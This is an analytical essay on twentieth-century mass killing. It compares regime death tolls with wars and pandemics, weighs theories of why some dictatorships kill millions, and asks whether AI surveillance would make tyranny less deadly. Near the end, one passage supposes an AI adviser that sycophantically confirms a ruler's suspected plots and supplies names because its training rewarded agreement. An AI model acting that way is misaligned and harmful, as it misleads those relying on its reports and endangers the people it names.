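As with famines, researchers usually have to estimate excess deaths in pandemics from poor registers. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 is the hardest modern pandemic to measure. Estimates run from about 17 million to 100 million deaths, and the usual figure is around 50 million. Few countries outside Europe and North America registered deaths reliably at the time. India probably lost more people than any other country, so revising its estimate changes the world total by millions. There is very little evidence for China or most of Africa. Doctors also recorded many influenza deaths as pneumonia. The low estimates rely on places with usable records, and the highest allow for a very large number of unrecorded deaths.

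AIDS has killed about 44 million people since the early 1980s, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease. It still kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

Countries reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, which is higher than the reported count because many countries tested few people or did not register every death. Estimates that include later years are mostly between 20 and 30 million.

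The Black Death of 1346–53 killed between a third and 60 per cent of Europeans, or about 25 to 50 million people. It also killed huge numbers in the Middle East and North Africa, and perhaps further east, but estimates of the world total are little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb use a world population of about 390 million for this period, so the European deaths alone were 6 to 13 per cent of humanity.

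| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Four regimes, broad count | 58 million | about 2% |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% |
| Influenza from 1918 | 50 million (17–100 million) | 2.8% (1–5.6%) |
| AIDS, to the end of 2024 | 44 million | about 0.7% |
| COVID-19 | 15–30 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| Black Death, Europe only | 25–50 million | 6–13% |

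The share for the four regimes is the sum of each regime's death toll as a percentage of the world's population at the time. By this measure, the regimes killed a smaller share of people than the Second World War or, on the usual estimate, the influenza pandemic. The two world wars and the influenza together killed about 7 per cent of the world's population, less than half of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. Only the Black Death comes near that threshold, and it may have exceeded it, but the number of deaths outside Europe is unknown.

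### Did totalitarian regimes kill more than most wars and pandemics?

The claim is true if it means most wars and pandemics, counted individually. Nearly all wars kill fewer than a million people. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed between one and four million each, far fewer than Stalin, Hitler or Mao did.

The claim is much less convincing for the largest disasters. The total of 58 million comes from four governments over about fifty years, so comparing it with one war or one pandemic makes the claim look stronger than it is. On its own, Mao's government caused more deaths than the First World War and probably more than COVID-19, but fewer than AIDS, the Second World War or the usual estimate for the 1918 influenza. Stalin's government caused fewer deaths than any of these wars or pandemics. Excluding deaths from famine, the middle count for all four governments together is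 roughly equal to COVID-19's toll.

Endemic diseases weaken the claim further. People seldom think of them as disasters, because the deaths come every year and mostly in poor countries. Smallpox, the clearest example, is usually estimated to have killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, even though vaccination ended natural transmission in 1977. That would be five times the broad count for the four regimes, and more than Rummel's highest figure for all the governments he studied.

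The smallpox estimate, which works out at nearly four million deaths a year, is very rough because most countries where the disease was common recorded only a small fraction of cases. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign, smallpox was still killing about two million people a year despite decades of vaccination in many countries, so a higher average earlier in the century is plausible. Even if the estimate is three times too high, smallpox would still have killed more people than Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot combined.

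## Why some dictatorships kill millions and most do not

Most dictatorships kill far fewer people than Stalin's, Hitler's, Mao's or Pol Pot's did. Rummel identified 432 state regimes of all kinds between 1900 and 1987, and found estimates of any democide for only 141. The likely death toll of a future tyranny therefore depends on what made the worst few so deadly. The main possible causes are unchecked power, war, revolution and ideology. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on much smaller killings.

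### Rummel's power thesis

Rummel's answer was that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". Rulers have to settle conflicts by compromise when they face voters, courts and rivals, but without these checks they can use force, and they tend to suspect plots everywhere. Rummel expected killing to rise faster and faster as power became more concentrated.

To test this, he scored each regime from 0 to 9 for how democratic it was and from 0 to 9 for how totalitarian it was, then combined the scores:

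power = totalitarian score + (9 − democratic score).

He compared the result with the logarithm of the number of people killed, so that going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 counts as much as going from one million to ten million. The correlation between power and the killing of a regime's own people was 0.55, so power alone accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation. Six variables together, including measures of war and rebellion, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in total democide. Ethnic diversity, education and economic development did not explain the killing.

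The fit looks better than it is, because Rummel picked the six variables from 24 candidates partly by seeing which worked best. His inflated death tolls distort this result less than his world total, since even a fivefold error is small on a logarithmic scale. The main weakness is the number of exceptions. As Harff points out, Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, but its executions number only in the hundreds, and Uzbekistan is similar. She concludes that power permits mass killing but is not its root cause.

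The Soviet Union after 1953 is another awkward case for Rummel's thesis. The Communist Party stayed in power for almost four decades after Stalin died and did not kill millions again. Rummel's test could not detect this change because he treated the Soviet Union as a single regime from 1917 onwards and added up all its killings. He argued, correctly, that power became less concentrated after Stalin. But the thesis cannot be disproved if a fall in killing is itself taken as proof that power has become less concentrated.

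*From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin, 2008) reports that institutional limits on a leader's power make mass killing less likely, while mass political participation alone makes it more likely. If this is right, elections offer little protection against a popular leader whom no court or legislature can stop.

### From crisis to mass killing

Nearly every genocide since 1955 began during or soon after a civil war, a revolution or some other political upheaval, but most upheavals do not lead to genocide. To find out why some do, Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the government or a rival authority went on to commit genocide or "politicide", her term for destroying a group because of its politics. She studied only countries already in crisis to avoid uninformative comparisons,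 such as Rwanda with Canada. The table shows the six conditions that best distinguished the 35 cases a year before the killing began.

| Condition in a country already in crisis | Odds of mass killing multiplied by | Chance of mass killing if no other condition applied |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 | 9% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.4 | 9% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 | 7% |
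| Rulers drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 7% |
| Rulers with an exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 7% |
| Severe upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.7 | 5% |

An exclusionary ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. The chance of mass killing was about 3 per cent with none of the six conditions and 90 per cent with all of them. Autocracy raised the odds more than any other condition, which supports Rummel. Still, an autocracy in crisis with no other warning sign had only a 9 per cent chance of committing mass killing. Ethnic diversity made no difference unless a minority held power.

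Harff's model describes the past better than it predicts the future. It correctly classified 26 of the 35 mass killings, but it gave 25 false alarms and missed Bosnia and Idi Amin's Uganda. Those results are for the cases Harff used to build the model, and Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that it gives no usable forecast without adjustments. The effects of ideology, earlier genocide and minority rule are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) shows that predictions can also change significantly depending on whether researchers use figures for democide or for genocide and politicide.

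Harff's results also explain little about why a few regimes killed millions. She counts a campaign as genocide even if it killed only hundreds of people, such as the roughly 900 Baha'is who died under Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. Her cases begin after Stalin and Hitler were dead. For China, they include 65,000 deaths in 1959 and 400,000 to 850,000 in the Cultural Revolution, but not the famine.

### Mass killing as a strategy

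Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, argues that undemocratic government and ethnic hatred matter much less than people commonly assume. He thinks a small group of powerful leaders chooses mass killing to reach its most important goals, often without much public support. His threshold for mass killing is 50,000 or more deliberate killings within five years, which is higher than Harff's. Stanton, in a review also called *Final Solutions*, notes that only three of the book's eight case studies fit the legal definition of genocide.

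Some of the goals are radical, such as Stalin's collectivization of farming, which meant taking land from millions of people who wanted to keep it. Other goals are military. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that cannot find the guerrillas can attack the villagers instead. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found strong evidence that governments often used mass killing as a calculated strategy against major guerrilla movements.

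Guerrilla war cannot explain the worst cases, however, because neither Stalin in 1937 nor Mao in 1958 was fighting a major insurgency. Van der Maat's *Genocidal Consolidation* finds that in about 40 per cent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Cambodia and Rwanda, the victims lived in territory the killers already controlled securely. It attributes this violence to rivalry within the ruling elite. This explanation fits the Cultural Revolution well, since Mao began it to defeat opponents in his own party.

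### Revolutionary leaders

Revolutionary leaders, who seize power and then overturn the existing institutions, are also more likely than other leaders to start mass killings. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders accounted for 13 per cent of the years in the data but started 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. After allowing for war, wealth, instability and type of government, Kim estimated that the risk of a mass killing starting in any given year was 1.3 per cent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under anyone else. Leaders who seized power without trying to transform society were not significantly more likely to start one than those who took office by the normal route.

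Kim suggests that revolutions bring to power people who want to remake society, tolerate risk and have already seen violence work. They often command a loyal party and army. The chaos after a revolution cannot be the whole explanation, because the risk was also high when these leaders had been in office for 10 to 25 years. Civil war raised the risk slightly more than a revolutionary leader did, but revolutionary leaders were also more dangerous than other leaders in peacetime. The increase was statistically clear only for revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology.

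Even so, most revolutionary leaders do not start mass killings. If the annual risk stayed at 1.3 per cent, a revolutionary who ruled for 20 years would have about a 23 per cent chance of starting one. Hitler would probably not count as a revolutionary in Kim's data, because he took office legally.

### Fanaticism, conquest and security

The LessWrong essay on ideological fanaticism gives beliefs a larger role. It describes fanatics as people who are certain they have the whole truth, divide the world into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between states, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed.

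Eight out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. The essay counts the Second World War as three of its ten entries, so it has fewer than ten separate cases. It also selects atrocities and then looks for fanatics behind them, so it cannot show how often fanatics gain power without killing on this scale. Harff's data help fill that gap. She classed the rulers of East Germany, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Bhutan and apartheid South Africa as having exclusionary ideologies for at least part of the period, but none of these countries appears in her list of genocides and politicides.

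One commenter on the essay argued that unequal power explains conquest better than fanaticism does. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting, and European colonizers had better weapons than the people whose land they took, so both could attack at little risk. Someone replied that the United States had an overwhelming military advantage from about 1990 to 2015, and that those years were unusually peaceful. On this view, the values of whoever holds the power matter most. The first commenter answered that values can change, so nobody should rely on a powerful state staying benevolent.

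The two explanations are compatible, since a conqueror needs both the means and the desire to kill. The American example is weak evidence that good values are enough, because it covers one country for 25 years, which is too short a time to judge the risk of such rare events.

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) also treats ideology as essential, but he puts less weight on utopian dreams and extraordinary hatred. He argues that the killers take ordinary ideas about national security to an extreme and come to believe that certain civilians are dangerous and guilty, that killing them is a duty, and that there is no alternative. Stalin's Terror fits this description closely, because its stated purpose was to remove people who might help an invader.

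This account also addresses a problem for the strategic one, which is that mass killing often harms the government that orders it. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany attacked. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many of the survivors to join the guerrillas. Leader Maynard argues that rulers expected such violence to work because of what they already believed about their victims. His theory fits Mao's famine less well, because the famine began with a utopian plan for the economy, though officials did treat peasants as thieves and hoarders when the grain ran short.

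### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen offered a different explanation for famines like Mao's. He argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, so a government that wants to prevent one can nearly always afford to. Rulers do not go hungry, but elections give them a reason to help people who do, and newspapers report where help is needed. Mao faced no elections, and his officials were afraid to report the truth. India has had severe food shortages since independence in 1947, but no famine comparable to the Bengal famine of 1943.

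The disputed cases depend on what counts as a substantial famine and as a democracy. Scholars disagree about how many people died in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967. Bangladesh had an elected government during its 1974 famine, and estimates of deaths range from the official 26,000 to more than a million. Sen's defenders can reply that this government was already restricting its opponents and soon set up a one-party state. In Niger in 2005, an elected president played down a food crisis that killed many children.

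The Irish famine of the 1840s shows why Sen specified an independent country. About a million people died under a government that answered to a parliament in London, and British newspapers reported the famine in detail. But most of the starving could not vote, and the parliament was elected mainly by people who had enough to eat.

Democracy also does less to prevent ordinary hunger than to prevent famine. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India in the mid-1980s had nearly four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Newspapers report a sudden famine much more readily than they report children dying of malnutrition every year.

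### Killing by democracies

Democracies have killed on a large scale too, mostly outside their own borders. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) reprints a table by the sociologist Gunnar Heinsohn that covers the twentieth century up to 1993. Its main figures, in millions, are below.

| Type of government | Own citizens killed | Others killed | Own citizens as a share of victims |
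|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.16 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Authoritarian | 26.1 | 2.6 | 91% |
| Marxist-Leninist | 101.9 | 8.4 | 92% |
| Other totalitarian | 1.3 | 26.4 | 5% |

Heinsohn must have relied on Rummel's figures for the table, because its rows, including deaths caused by guerrillas, add up to 169,199,000, almost exactly Rummel's original world total. The table therefore includes Rummel's inflated Soviet death toll and his early, very low estimate of colonial deaths, and it is not independent evidence for his thesis.

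Undemocratic rulers such as Leopold caused many of the 50 million colonial deaths that Rummel later counted. But if democracies were responsible for even a fifth of them, the democratic total would rise from two million to about 12 million. That would still be far below the Marxist-Leninist total, even after Rummel's figures for Stalin and Mao are corrected.

The colonial toll rises further if famine deaths are counted the same way they are for Mao. Famines in British India killed perhaps 25 to 30 million people, most of them in the nineteenth century, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed another two to three million. Britain was only partly democratic for much of this time, and its Indian subjects had no vote in British elections.

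Statistical studies tend to leave out this kind of killing. Harff excluded the killings in Angola in 1961 and 1962 because Angola was then a colony. *Civilized Barbarism* points out that most research on harm to civilians in war covers civil wars or wars between states and neglects colonial wars. One such colonial war was the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain fought Dutch-speaking settlers in South Africa. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes uses it as a case study of how indiscriminate violence against civilians can defeat guerrillas.

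Rummel expected his thesis to explain killings abroad poorly because, he argued, democracies at war give their armed forces secrecy and almost absolute power within a limited area. His test found no significant link between a regime's power and the number of foreigners it killed. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that democracy protects people who can vote against the government. Even this claim has exceptions. When a Marxist revolt threatened to overthrow Sri Lanka's elected government in 1989, army and police death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

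Smaller killings by democracies are common. *We looked at 40 years of government data* (Cingranelli and Mark, 2026) describes a database that applies the same test to every country. It records an atrocity in any year when a government carries out widespread killings outside the law and makes widespread use of torture, political imprisonment or enforced disappearance. India, a democracy, met this test in 38 of the 42 years from 1981 to 2022, as often as Iran. The United States would meet it for 2025, when police killed 1,313 people.

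A yearly yes-or-no test like this hides differences in scale. The American figure includes shootings that the authorities judged justified, and the method would put the United States in the same broad category as a government that killed a million people. Cingranelli and Mark grade severity by how many kinds of abuse are widespread, not by the number of dead. Their data are good evidence that elections do not stop governments from killing illegally, but do not show that democracies are as likely as dictatorships to kill millions.

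### Manipulation in place of terror

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that recent dictators rely less on mass violence and more on manipulating information. They found that dictators who took power more recently tended to kill and imprison fewer political opponents. Many of these rulers hold elections they are unlikely to lose, bring the main media under their influence, and try to look competent rather than frightening. They prosecute critics for tax fraud or libel and conceal violence instead of advertising it. Guriev and Treisman accept that some dictators still rule mainly by fear.

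If the trend continues, a future tyranny could be much less deadly than those of the twentieth century, because rulers have less need to kill when the public believes they are capable. The trend could reverse if the manipulation stops working. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of people within days during protests, according to Cingranelli and Mark.

Iran is a poor test of the general trend because it never fitted the newer model well. Its government came out of a revolution and has an official religious ideology, which Harff classed as exclusionary. She estimates that the regime killed between 10,000 and 20,000 people in a campaign from 1981 to 1992. Iran had several of the warning signs that she and Kim identified. But the killings show that a modern dictatorship can still shoot thousands of its citizens in public when it feels threatened.

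Cingranelli and Mark's wider figures are harder to reconcile with a decline in violence. They found atrocities in 47 countries in 2022, more than in any earlier year of their data. They attribute some of the rise to better reporting but believe much of it is real. Both findings could be right if more governments are killing some people while fewer are killing very large numbers.

The killings in Iran also took a far smaller share of the population than the Great Terror did. Even 10,000 deaths would be about one in 9,000 Iranians, whereas Stalin's police shot about one in every 235 Soviet citizens in 1937 and 1938.

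## Whether better surveillance would reduce killing

Most of the people Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938 were no threat to him. The police had quotas to fill and a poor idea of who the real opponents were. The best argument that an AI-enabled tyranny would kill fewer people is that a ruler who could read every message and recognize every face would know who the opponents were and could leave everyone else alone. Even the opponents might survive, because the police could jail them or keep them apart before they became dangerous.

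The argument that better surveillance would reduce killing works well for a ruler who only wants to stay in power. But Stalin, Hitler and Mao all had other aims, and better surveillance would have helped them pursue those too.

### Removing enemies until the ruler is safe

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. The 2006 version of their paper sets out the model in full. In it, Gregory and colleagues divide the population into enemies, who would join a revolt that could succeed, and passive citizens, who put up with the regime. The model has three main quantities:

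- *α* is the share of the population who are enemies.
- *θ* is the share of enemies above which a revolt would succeed, so a secure ruler has a high *θ*.
- *ρ* is the probability that the secret police label a person correctly, whether as an enemy or as passive.

The ruler removes people the police labelled as enemies until the share of real enemies left in the population falls to *θ*. Removal can mean execution, prison or exile, and the model does not distinguish between them.

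Because the police make mistakes, only a fraction *q* of the people they label as enemies really are:

*q* = *ρα* / (*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)).

If the ruler removes a share *m* of the population, *α* − *qm* enemies remain among 1 − *m* people. Setting that ratio equal to *θ* gives

*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*q* − *θ*).

Suppose enemies are 10 per cent of the population and the ruler must reduce them to 5 per cent. Then *m* = 0.05 / (*q* − 0.05), so *m* depends heavily on how well the police identify enemies.

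| Accuracy of the police (*ρ*) | Real enemies among those labelled (*q*) | Share of population removed (*m*) | Innocent people removed, as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 99% | 92% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 69% | 20% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 are enemies of the ruler. Police who classify people correctly 90 per cent of the time would list 90 of the enemies and 90 of the 900 others, so half the people on the list would be innocent. If the police were less than about 68 per cent accurate, the ruler could remove everyone on the list and still face too many enemies.

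Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent roughly halves the number of people removed and spares more than nine in ten of the innocent ones, which strongly supports the optimistic argument. But a ruler with perfect information would still remove 5.3 per cent of the population, or 5.3 million people in a country of 100 million. By comparison, Stalin's police shot about 0.4 per cent of Soviet citizens in the Great Terror. The example's percentages are invented, but they show that the death toll depends at least as much on whether the ruler shoots people or locks them up as on how accurately the police choose them.

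The number of people removed also depends on how secure the ruler is. With police who are 90 per cent accurate, a ruler who could tolerate enemies making up only 2 per cent of the population would have to remove 17 per cent of the population, while one who could tolerate 10 per cent would remove nobody. Surveillance might therefore also save lives by making revolts so hard to organize that the ruler can ignore most of the people who want one.

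In the model, the ruler can also hold elections instead of using repression. Better information makes elections less attractive because it makes repression easier. Surveillance could therefore make tyranny more common, though milder.

### Three campaigns in the Soviet archives

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with three of Stalin's campaigns. In 1930 the police targeted kulaks, whom neighbours could identify by their land and livestock. They shot or imprisoned about 65,000 people, close to Moscow's limit of 60,000. The leadership refused requests for higher limits and complained when officials dispossessed poorer peasants by mistake. About a third of the people arrested that year were shot or sent to a camp.

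In 1937 the targets were much vaguer, and the police shot or imprisoned 85 per cent of the people they arrested. Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint a month, with little effect. Yezhov told his officers it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". The model predicts this pattern when a ruler fears many enemies and cannot tell who they are.

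The Soviet police had plenty of data in 1937. They had some 500,000 informants, and millions of citizens carried internal passports that recorded their class and nationality. The police had collected far more information since 1930, but it had become less accurate, largely because so much of it came from denunciations and torture. One prisoner in Novosibirsk named five more conspirators and two witnesses. If each of them had named seven more people, the list would soon have included most of the city. An AI system trained on files like these would learn whom the police tended to convict, which is a poor guide to who was plotting.

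Stalin also reportedly said that the killing would serve its purpose even if only 5 per cent of the victims were real enemies. In the worked example, that is worse than choosing victims at random, since 10 per cent of them would then be enemies. The remark makes more sense if he thought enemies were rare but even one could do terrible damage. The model leaves this out because it treats all enemies as equally dangerous.

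The campaigns against national minorities are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that better surveillance would reduce killing. Gregory and colleagues rate the police's information about these groups as extremely good, because passports showed who belonged to them. Yet the police shot about 72 per cent of the people they convicted in these operations, compared with about half under Order 00447 and 28 per cent in the campaign against the kulaks. The approach of war may explain some of the difference. But the police knew only who was Polish or German, which was very weak evidence of disloyalty. One interrogator admitted to a Polish prisoner that the police had nothing against him, but said he had to sign because of his nationality. Even the ethnic labels could be false. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the German operation were German.

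Three campaigns are too few to test the model properly, and the paper claims only that the evidence is consistent with it. Nobody can measure how many enemies Stalin believed he had, so one can explain almost any number of victims by assuming a large enough figure. The model also leaves out the possibility that terror creates new enemies, and it does not explain why the campaign of 1937 went so far beyond its original quotas.

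### Secret police and violence

Other dictatorships provide better evidence that information can reduce violence. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that dictators cannot guard fully against both coups and popular revolts. A ruler who fears a coup splits the security services into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow, loyal group. These agencies gather poor intelligence about the wider population and have reasons to outdo one another in violence. A ruler who fears revolt more builds a single agency with members from across society. That agency learns more about ordinary people and relies more on surveillance and targeted arrests.

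Dictatorships can differ greatly in how many people they kill. Brazil's military government killed 18 people a year, while Argentina's killed 1,280. Greitens also compares the size of internal security forces. The Soviet Union had one officer for every 5,830 people, and the Gestapo had one for every 2,000. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one for every 166, or one for every 67 if informants are included. East Germany killed very few of its citizens by comparison.

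*Secret police organizations and state repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) cites several studies that link better information to less indiscriminate violence. One of them, a comparison of communist Bulgaria and Iraq, finds that Bulgaria replaced mass repression with targeted repression as its security service learned more about individual citizens.

The pattern has exceptions. North Korea has one security officer or informant for every 40 people, a higher ratio than East Germany had, and some of the worst human rights abuses in the world. Soviet troops also protected East Germany's government, so the Stasi's files cannot fully explain the country's low death toll. In Chile, violence fell after the junta unified its secret police in 1977, but by then the junta had already killed, jailed or driven abroad much of the opposition.

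Greitens explains state violence partly by the quality of a state's intelligence and partly by what its agents gain from violence. Cameras would not change what the agents gain, because a ruler who still feared a coup could give the same software to several rival agencies.

### Cameras and arrests in China

China has tested digital surveillance on a much larger scale. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the fact that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions. A ruler who cannot identify determined opponents has to keep everyone else content, for example with welfare and public services, so that few people join a protest. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone else content.

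The test uses the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005, ahead of some 280 others. Xu compared spending changes in the two groups and found that early completion raised local security spending by roughly 4 to 12 per cent. Welfare spending grew more slowly where the system was complete.

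The second phase added street cameras in about 650 pilot counties. These counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. Known political imprisonment therefore almost doubled, but the increase was only about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. Human rights groups compiled the data and must have missed many cases. By 2017 the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

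This supports the claim that surveillance makes repression more selective. It also shows that selective repression can mean more prisoners, because the police can act against people they would once have missed. Xu suggests that early arrests reduce the need for more violent crackdowns later, but the study measures spending and detentions, not deaths.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest. This makes its effect on protest hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also had the most unrest. They therefore looked at weather that tends to bring people out to protest, and found that it led to less unrest where the police had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places differ) in police facial recognition weakened the effect of the weather by a quarter,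 or by half when the police had also bought more cameras. AI bought by other parts of the government made no clear difference.

If better surveillance prevents protests, soldiers have fewer occasions to fire on a crowd, as Iranian forces did in January 2026. That probably saves lives in the short run, but it also makes the government harder to remove, so people spend longer under a regime that may later kill on a larger scale.

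### Xinjiang

The harshest use of this technology has been in Xinjiang, a region in western China that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. From 2017 the authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, often without trial. Outside estimates of the number held are commonly around a million.

The police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records to identify people for investigation. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps. Reasons for suspicion included using certain phone apps and having contacts abroad.

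*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares this platform with five other systems, including some in democracies. The features it argues enable repression include using administrative records for political punishment and encoding traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. In Xinjiang, very detailed surveillance did not protect ordinary people, because officials treated normal religious and family life as a sign of danger.

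Xinjiang still gives some support to the idea of a less bloody tyranny. Former prisoners have described torture and deaths in custody, but there is no good evidence of executions on anything like the scale of the Great Terror. The government detained a large part of a minority and later released many of them. Births also fell steeply as officials enforced limits on family size, partly through sterilization. Preventing births can be genocide even though it adds nothing to the death toll. Foreign investigators cannot work freely in the region, so the number who died in custody is unknown.

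### Lists of people to kill

Accurate information saves innocent people only if the ruler is willing to spare them. For a regime that wants to destroy a whole group, *ρ* is roughly the share of its members the police can find. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the share who escape from one in ten to one in a hundred.

The Netherlands had excellent population registers, which recorded religion, and identity cards that were hard to forge. After the German invasion, officials used these records to help compile lists of Jews. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and a quarter in France. The death rate was also higher because the Nazi party and the SS had more control over the occupation there than in Belgium or France, and because the flat, crowded country had few places to hide. But members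 of the Dutch resistance thought the records dangerous enough to set fire to the Amsterdam registry in 1943. Sania and colleagues cite Nazi Germany's use of IBM machines to organize genocide as an early example of the same danger.

Better surveillance would not have saved most of Hitler's 11 million victims. The Germans killed most of them for belonging to a group, so knowing that a particular Jew or Soviet prisoner was harmless would have changed nothing. Many Jews survived only because the Germans did not know who or where they were.

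### A wider definition of an enemy

Even a ruler who cares only about staying in power might use better information to look for more enemies. In the worked example, police who were 90 per cent accurate led the ruler to remove 11 per cent of the population. Suppose the police become 99 per cent accurate, but their new tools pick up so many private complaints that the ruler now regards 20 per cent of people as enemies. To reduce that share to 5 per cent, the ruler would have to remove 16.5 per cent of the population, because the wider definition of an enemy outweighs the gain in accuracy.

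Xu considered whether police in China had widened the definition of a radical to include people for what they read online. Most of those detained for online activity had used the internet to organize opposition, and removing the internet cases from the data did not change the result. These findings are reassuring, but they cover only one group of known prisoners, and the definition clearly did widen in Xinjiang.

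People also adapt to surveillance. If complaining to a friend can lead to arrest, they stop complaining, and the ruler learns less about what they think. A frightened ruler may then take silence as a sign of hidden disloyalty, as Stalin did. AI could partly overcome this by detecting clues that people cannot easily hide, such as whom they meet, but those clues are ambiguous.

The AI system that interprets the surveillance may tell the ruler what he wants to hear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, lists this fault, sycophancy, among those that AI systems have already shown. Out of fear, Mao's officials reported harvests that did not exist. An AI adviser could make similarly false reports because its training had rewarded it for agreeing with the ruler. It might confirm that a suspected plot was real and supply a list of names. A ruler could try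 to train the system to be blunt, or check one system against another, but he would first have to want to hear bad news.

### Whether better data would have prevented the famines

Famine caused more than half of the deaths under the four deadliest regimes, so better information could save the most lives by preventing it. The most hopeful case is China under Mao, where satellite images could have shown in 1958 that the reported record harvests were false, and the state could have taken less grain. Meng and colleagues attributed 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths to quotas that did not adjust to the real harvest. If about 30 million people died, accurate data might have saved 10 to 13 million of them.

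Better surveillance would have reduced the deaths under Mao only if he had acted on the data. In 1959 he already knew that the state was taking too much from the peasants, but he purged the minister who criticized the policy. Precise figures from a machine might have been harder to dismiss than a rival's complaints, and would have removed the excuse that nobody knew. But a leader who treats criticism of a policy as treason can order the machine's operators to change its assumptions.

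Better data would probably have made less difference in the Soviet Union. An accurate estimate of the 1932 harvest might have led Stalin to lower the grain quotas sooner, but by January 1933 he was knowingly turning back hungry peasants while the state still had grain reserves.

Better surveillance could even have made both famines worse. Officials searched homes for hidden grain, and the grain they missed may have kept some families alive. A state that could track every sack would have missed less. It could also have stopped more people from fleeing. Xu describes how China's Golden Shield alerts local police when a petitioner on their list books a ticket to Beijing, so that officers can stop the journey. Stalin's police had to catch hungry peasants on the roads and at railway stations. Around a million people fled Kazakhstan during the famine there, and a system like China's could have stopped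 many of them.

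## Whether AI would remove the limits on a killing state

Even the deadliest governments of the twentieth century eventually stopped killing people by the million. Foreign armies defeated Hitler and Pol Pot, Stalin died, and Mao retreated from the Great Leap Forward. These dictators also needed soldiers to obey orders and workers to keep the economy going. If AI freed a dictator from all of these limits, mass killing could go on for much longer, though a dictator that secure might have fewer reasons to kill.

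### How the killing ended

| Killing | What ended it | Same ruler still in power? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet famine, 1933 | Some relief grain and a better harvest | Yes |
| Great Terror, 1938 | An order from Stalin's government | Yes |
| Nazi mass murder, 1945 | Military defeat | No |
| Stalin's camps and deportations, 1953 | His death | No |
| Chinese famine, 1961–62 | Retreat from the Great Leap Forward | Yes |
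| Khmer Rouge killings, 1979 | Vietnamese invasion | No |

The two famines caused about 35 million of the 58 million deaths in the broad count, and both ended while the ruler who had caused them was still in power. Stalin also ended the Great Terror himself. In November 1938 his government abolished the troikas, and he soon replaced Yezhov and later had him shot.

These retreats probably happened partly because the rulers depended on the people who were dying. Starving peasants could not feed the cities, and the Terror was removing managers and army officers shortly before a war. A ruler with automated farms and factories would feel less of this pressure.

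Stalin's death made a more lasting difference. As Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people afterwards, although the Communist Party ruled until 1991. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, nearly half of those in the camps. They had a personal interest in ending the terror, because Stalin had killed many of their colleagues and might have turned on them next.

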